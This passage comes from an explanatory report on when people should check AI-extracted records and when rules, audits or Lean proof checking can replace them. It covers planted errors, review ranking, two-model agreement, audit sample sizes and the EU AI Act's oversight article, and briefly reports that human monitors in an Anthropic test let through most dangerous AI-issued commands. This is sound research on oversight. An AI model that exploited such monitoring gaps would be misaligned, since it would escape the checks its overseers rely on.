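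The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected images sometimes look unrealistic, and a screener who learns to recognise fakes may score well without getting better at finding weapons. Omissions are another problem. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. A team that plants only wrong numbers will probably overestimate how much its reviewers catch.

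It is less clear whether planting errors helps reviewers detect real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses of rare targets, mainly those that resembled the planted ones. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it takes a second person's time to read each case.

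A short warm-up might have some of the same effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a brief block with many targets, and feedback on each one, made people more willing to report targets in the longer blocks that followed. A review team could start each session with a few records in which half the values are wrong. Reviewers who report errors more readily will probably also raise more false alarms.

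These experiments involved searching images, and the results may differ for text records. In AI review, planted errors have mostly served to measure attention, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands.

### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each remedy helps people catch errors, and not how large the benefit might be.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on review time |
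|---|---|---|
| 1. Source passage beside each value | Several experiments with people, mostly favourable | 21% to 38% less in two studies of links |
| 2. Cognitive forcing | One clear experiment with people, mixed results since | 30 seconds more per item for a forced wait |
| 3. Planted errors | Experiments on image search, with mixed results | 10% more if one is added per ten items |
| 4. Fields that may stay empty | Tests on models, with a large effect in a strong one | Longer checks of empty fields |
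| 5. Objections from a second model | Scores from AI raters | Unknown |
| 6. Tool receipts | A synthetic benchmark | Unknown for people |
| 7. Uncertainty marks | Experiments with people, with no clear gain in accuracy | None in one study, longer in another |

Uncertainty marks rank last because researchers have tested them on people and found little benefit, whereas tool receipts and second-model objections have not yet been tested this way. Fields that can be left empty rank in the middle, but they are worth including in almost any schema because they take minutes to add and can stop some invented values from reaching the reviewer.

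## When can a rule take the place of a human reviewer?

A rule can replace a reviewer if it determines whether an output is correct, as a proof checker does for a mathematical proof. Few documents can be checked this way. For the rest, a team can stop reviewing once audits show that errors are too rare to be worth looking for, but those results apply only to the kind of task audited. Otherwise, rules can decide which outputs a person reviews.

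### The two positions

One reason to keep a human reviewer is that a wrong value can still satisfy every rule. Most of the errors left in a record after the rules have been applied therefore take judgement to find, and the reviewer is the only check on them. A reviewer can also notice something that no field covers, such as a trial that stopped early, and can be held accountable for the decision.

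The case for replacement starts from how badly people often check. Anthropic's paid testers let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and the readers in Khoobi and colleagues' X-ray study ended up further from the experts than the AI alone. Reviewers also add errors of their own. Suppose that a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong values but replaces 1% of correct values with wrong ones. If q is the error rate before review, checking reduces the number of errors only if

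0.70q > 0.01(1 − q),

which requires q to be above about 1.4%. At lower error rates, the records would be more accurate if nobody touched them. Good rules and a good model could bring the error rate below that point, and review would then take time and make the data worse.

Both arguments can hold for different outputs. They conflict over whether a team can tell, before anyone has looked at the outputs, which ones are safe to leave unreviewed.

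### Rules that choose what a person sees

Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a system that handled about 80,000 claims in Portugal from people who had paid for energy-saving work on their homes, such as new windows or solar panels. Each claim came with eleven documents on average, and reviewers had a checklist of more than 80 items. GPT-4o extracted values from the documents, such as the invoice total and the buyer's name, and software compared them with what the applicant had entered. The software marked matching items as needing no verification and flagged mismatches for a manual check.

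A match is good evidence that the model read the invoice correctly, because a misread figure is unlikely to match the one the applicant typed by chance. The comparison doesn't protect against a forged invoice, though.

The researchers examined about 7,000 fields from 200 claims and judged that 76% needed no manual review, because the system's output was either correct or wrong in a way that a reviewer would recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. They could sort the fields this way because they knew the right answers. In daily use, the software can check only whether two values match, so the 76% does not show how many fields a reviewer could safely skip.

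The 76% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that 88% of outputs were accurate, since all of those should have counted as needing no review. The 76% may be an average over sections of different sizes, or it may exclude mismatches that the system flagged correctly but that still need human review.

Evaluation time fell by only about a fifth. The reviewers had a lot of other manual work, and some lost confidence in the system after minor errors or false alerts. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which suggests fewer wrongful refusals. Appeals are a poor measure of wrongful payments, because people don't appeal against money they should not have received.

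Marques and colleagues treat all the system's outputs as recommendations, so that a human reviewer stays accountable. Their second system, which summarised applications for business grants, shows that an accountable reviewer may still change very little. On 50 past applications, which reviewers had summarised without AI, the model's summaries scored below 0.35 on standard measures of shared wording, where 1 means identical. On 11 new applications, where reviewers had the AI's summary in front of them, the scores were above 0.9. The reviewers had evidently kept nearly all of the AI's text, though the researchers present the higher scores as greater consistency.

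### Which outputs should a person check first?

When reviewers have time for only some outputs, the obvious policy is to send them the ones most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, show that this can waste their time. They propose ranking answers by

risk × repairability × seriousness / cost of review,

where repairability is how clearly the available evidence points to a correction. They compared the two rankings on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough review time for 20% of the answers.

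| | Ranked by risk alone | Ranked by the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left unrepaired | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, so at least 60% went unreviewed under either ranking. Ranking by risk alone led to about 43 repairs, while the full formula led to about 102.

No people took part in this test. Fixed rules decided which errors were repairable, and the measure did not count finding and withholding a wrong answer as a success, although a reviewer should often do that. The full formula also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run, it selected nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated what the evidence covered. For the trial team, a ranking like this would send miscopied totals to the reviewer but not misread outcomes. Software is also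 most likely to learn to fix errors that have one obvious correction, so a team might prefer to save its reviewers for the others.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study how to filter AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems, where few solutions are correct and experts have time to read only some. Their filter is meant to reject as many wrong solutions as possible without rejecting more than a set share of the correct ones, such as 5%. A model first searches each solution, as a whole and in parts, for possible errors. In a separate step, a model checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This cut the number of wrong solutions that reached the experts by 46% on average compared with polling a model several times about the whole solution, and by 57% after extra training.

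Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, f the share of correct ones that the filter rejects, and g the share of wrong ones that it rejects. For each correct solution that gets through, the experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − g) / (p(1 − f))

solutions. In one of the tests, with f held to 5%, g was 38% with polling, 70% with the new method and 90% after training. If 5% of all solutions were correct, the experts would read about 13, 7 and 3 solutions for each correct one.

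Nobody looks again at the trial records that the filter passes, so the trial team has to limit the share of wrong records that get through. With Nie and colleagues' filter, the mistake to limit is rejecting a correct solution, because nobody looks again at the solutions it rejects. Measuring the share of wrong records that get through requires records known to be wrong. If a filter stops all 59 wrong records in a test, the team can be 95% confident that it lets through fewer than 5% of wrong records. If 5% of records are wrong, finding 59 of them means checking about 1,200. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch.

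### When two models agree

A team can also have two models fill in the same record and send only the disagreements to a person. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tried this on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per study.

| Result | Fields (of 384) |
|---|---|
| Both models fully correct | 315 |
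| Both partly correct | 28 |
| Both wrong | 15 |
| The two models did differently well | 26 |

The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95%), but the categories in its results table add up to 339 (88%).

The models gave the same correct or partly correct answer in 342 fields, so a person would have had to review only about a tenth of all the fields. But at least 27 of the shared answers were incomplete, usually because a minor detail such as a range was missing. The paper does not report how often the models gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5.2's answer was incomplete or wrong in 56 fields. A team that used its answers and reviewed only the disagreements would have missed between 27 and 42 of these faults, or about half to three-quarters.

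Agreement would be a much better filter if the two models made their mistakes independently. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong, so by chance both would have been wrong in about 1.4 fields (25 × 21/384). They were both wrong in 15, about eleven times as many.

The two models likely share errors for several reasons. Some fields are hard for any reader, and the models sometimes mixed up the first surgery and the repeat one when recording the surgical technique. Both models received the same instructions, so an ambiguous field description could cause the same error in both. They were probably also trained on much of the same text. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which two students and a surgical resident compiled.

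A second model reading the same report therefore adds less evidence than a second source. If a trial's public registry entry also gives the number of participants randomised, comparing the record with that entry could expose an error that both models made when reading the report. Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend the two-model method only as a first pass, with a person verifying the results.

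### How many clean audits would end review?

In Lijo's search model, checking stops paying when the error rate falls below q†. A team can stop only if it knows that the rate is that low, and it can learn this only by auditing finished outputs. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in k audits is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q†, the team needs this chance to be at most 5% when q = q†, so

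k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†.

In Lijo's worked case, where a missed error takes ten hours to fix, q† is 0.85% and the team needs 352 audits without a single error. The other rows of the table apply the same formulas to different costs.

| Time lost to one missed error | Error rate below which checking does not pay | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.5% | 65 |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
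| 100 hours | 0.083% | About 3,600 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0083% | About 36,000 |

Ending review this way is therefore realistic when mistakes cost little and almost impossible when they are very expensive. It is also harder than it looks from the table. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below 0.85%, has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If one error turns up, the team needs about 560 audits in total. And if the auditors miss 30% of errors, as human reviewers easily might, the team needs 504 clean results instead of 352.

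The audits must also cover the same kind of task as the work that will go unreviewed. A new model, a reworded prompt, a changed schema or a different type of document can change the error rate, so the count of clean records should start again after any of these changes. For the trial team, 352 clean records from recent journal articles would not justify skipping the check on scanned reports from the 1980s. The team could also end review one field at a time. The total randomised might pass its audits long before the primary outcome does, and the reviewer could then check only the outcome.

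Lijo's experiment with company figures came close to meeting this standard. None of the 140 drafts contained an error, which puts the drafting AI's error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check became worthwhile only at 4.5%, so by these numbers nobody needed to review the drafts. However, they came from only 20 sets of filings, so they were not fully independent tests. In a separate comparison, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

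### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics provides the best case for replacing a human reviewer with a rule. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a proof for a computer to check. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, a proof written for people skips obvious steps, but Lean requires every step. If any step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof.

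On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The proofs establish that, in ordinary arithmetic, the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

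Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. No reviewer could read that much code carefully in a reasonable time, and none has to. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Aaronson is a specialist in the field, but by his own account he understood only a little of how the proofs work when he wrote this.

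Reading a proof is a weak safeguard by comparison. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and three of those without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's post on a blog about Lean, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nie and colleagues report that their AI filter found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints it examined.

### Checking the statement

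A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might write in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the condition too strict is more dangerous. If the author mistyped the condition so that n had to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would satisfy it. The statement would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

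Checking a statement can take much longer than reading one line, because the definitions it depends on must be checked too. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, draws on more than 250,000 lines of Lean. A person would need to check only the definitions, which take up about 5,600 of those lines, or one in 45. But in November 2026 Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, warns that a formal statement can miss nuances of the original, and relies on careful human review to catch this.

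Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code omits the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than it does. A reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean" could still assume that Lean has checked the main theorem, just as a reader could assume too much from a "passed validation" mark on a record.

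Lean can have bugs too, and its developers have had to fix one that made its proof checking less reliable. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a presentation from Lean's creator, notes that Lean has several independent kernels, the small programs that check proofs. A false proof would have to pass every kernel used, so running more than one greatly reduces the risk of accepting it.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority, and says he does not *know* a result is true until he has studied it himself. This is a good argument for reading proofs to understand them, but a weaker one for reading them to find errors, because Lean finds errors far better than a tired reader does.

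### What do most documents lack?

The trial record has nothing that corresponds to a formal statement, because no definition in the schema covers every report in advance. For VP ≠ VNP, mathematicians can write down exactly what has to be true, and the definitions settle every case. But "the number of people randomised" becomes ambiguous when a report describes people who were randomised by mistake and removed the next day.

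The record also lacks a chain of steps that a computer could check. A quotation links 421 to a sentence, but deciding whether the sentence supports the field's value requires understanding English, and no rule can verify that step the way Lean verifies a line of algebra. A record that omits the early stopping also passes the rules, whereas Lean would reject a proof that omitted a necessary step.

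For some fields in ordinary documents, a rule can replace the reviewer's check for copying errors. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, chosen so that the whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. A random misreading passes this test only about once in 97 times, and a single wrong digit never does. The test is better than a person at finding copying errors, so a reviewer gains little by comparing the digits by eye. But if an invoice shows the buyer's account as well as the seller's, the model can copy the wrong one accurately, and the number will still pass. The reviewer therefore still has to check that the model chose the right account, unless the company can compare the number with one already on file for that supplier.

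It is therefore easier to decide whether a rule can replace a reviewer field by field than for a whole document. In Microsoft's shift summaries, for instance, a rule can replace the reviewer for the copied fields but not for the classifications.

### Judgement moves to whoever writes the rules

A rule that replaces a reviewer still depends on human judgement, because someone has already decided which fields exist, which answers the list allows and how large a difference counts as a mismatch. In the trial schema, whoever wrote the options "relapse" and "other" decided how much detail about the outcome would be recorded, and whoever left out a field for early stopping decided that it would not be recorded.

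In their ranking, Park and colleagues rated a wrong number as easy to repair, with a seriousness of 1, and an overstated scope as hard to repair, with a seriousness of 2. Those few ratings largely determined which errors would go unreviewed. The researchers describe them as assumptions to be tested, but in a working system they could easily become permanent settings that nobody checks.

The rules also determine what counts as an error. Vivekanantha and colleagues required every average to include all the measures of spread that the study reported, and every count to include a percentage. An answer that gave the right average but left out a reported range was only partly correct. This standard is reasonable for a team that plans to combine the results statistically, but needlessly strict for one that wants a quick overview.

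A mistake in a rule affects every record the rule handles, while a reviewer's mistake usually affects only one. In the Portuguese programme, a badly chosen rule for matching addresses would have applied to 80,000 claims. In one of the paper's sample reports, the applicant gave number 17, but the property register lists both number 17 and number 18B on the street, so the system flags the address for a manual check. A looser rule might have accepted the match, while a stricter one might also have flagged harmless spelling differences. After talking to the reviewers, Marques and colleagues chose to give priority to reducing false alerts.

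Rules also have advantages over individual judgement. They treat identical cases alike, and anyone with access can read them, test them on old records and argue about them. A reviewer's lapse in attention leaves nothing similar to examine. But someone has to do this work. Weng and colleagues found many missing checks, which suggests that rule-writers often get less scrutiny than the reviewers their rules might replace.

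The trial team could review the schema itself. A specialist in trials, as well as the engineer, would read the field definitions. The team would then run the rules on a few dozen old reports with known answers and examine the wrong records that passed. This review takes a few days and is done once, whereas checking every record takes time throughout the project.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act classes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

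Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk but generally does not require a person to check each output, so it does not settle whether rules should support reviewers or replace them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some uses by police and border authorities can be exempt. A provider could have people review only selected outputs and still comply with Article 14 if the people in charge can understand and overrule the selection.

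Much data extraction may fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people, and its introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption makes sense for copying invoice lines, which involves little judgement, but filling in a field like the primary outcome involves more.

The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So there is no experience yet of how well Article 14 works.

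In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe, which lets agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review.

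Much of the evidence on reviewers supports the first part of his argument. Telling people about automation bias probably helps little too, since Beck and colleagues' participants did not become more careful even after seeing the AI make mistakes.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails under particular conditions that organisations can change. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. A judge who sees only a defendant's risk score lacks access to the relevant facts, whereas a reviewer with the trial report open has it. People using LEADS did correct many of that model's errors. Green's criticism therefore applies less to extraction from a source than to predictions about people, which nobody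 can check when they are made.

Another reply is that a person in charge does more than catch individual errors. Someone has to hear complaints, notice when a system starts to fail in a new way, and switch it off. This is a reason to have a responsible person, but not to have people read every record, because an overseer who misses half of all wrong fields can still do these things.

Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet for record checking than for most government decisions. An agency can plant errors, count how many its reviewers catch, and compare audited results with and without review. If records are equally accurate without review, the reviewers would do more good auditing samples and improving the rules.
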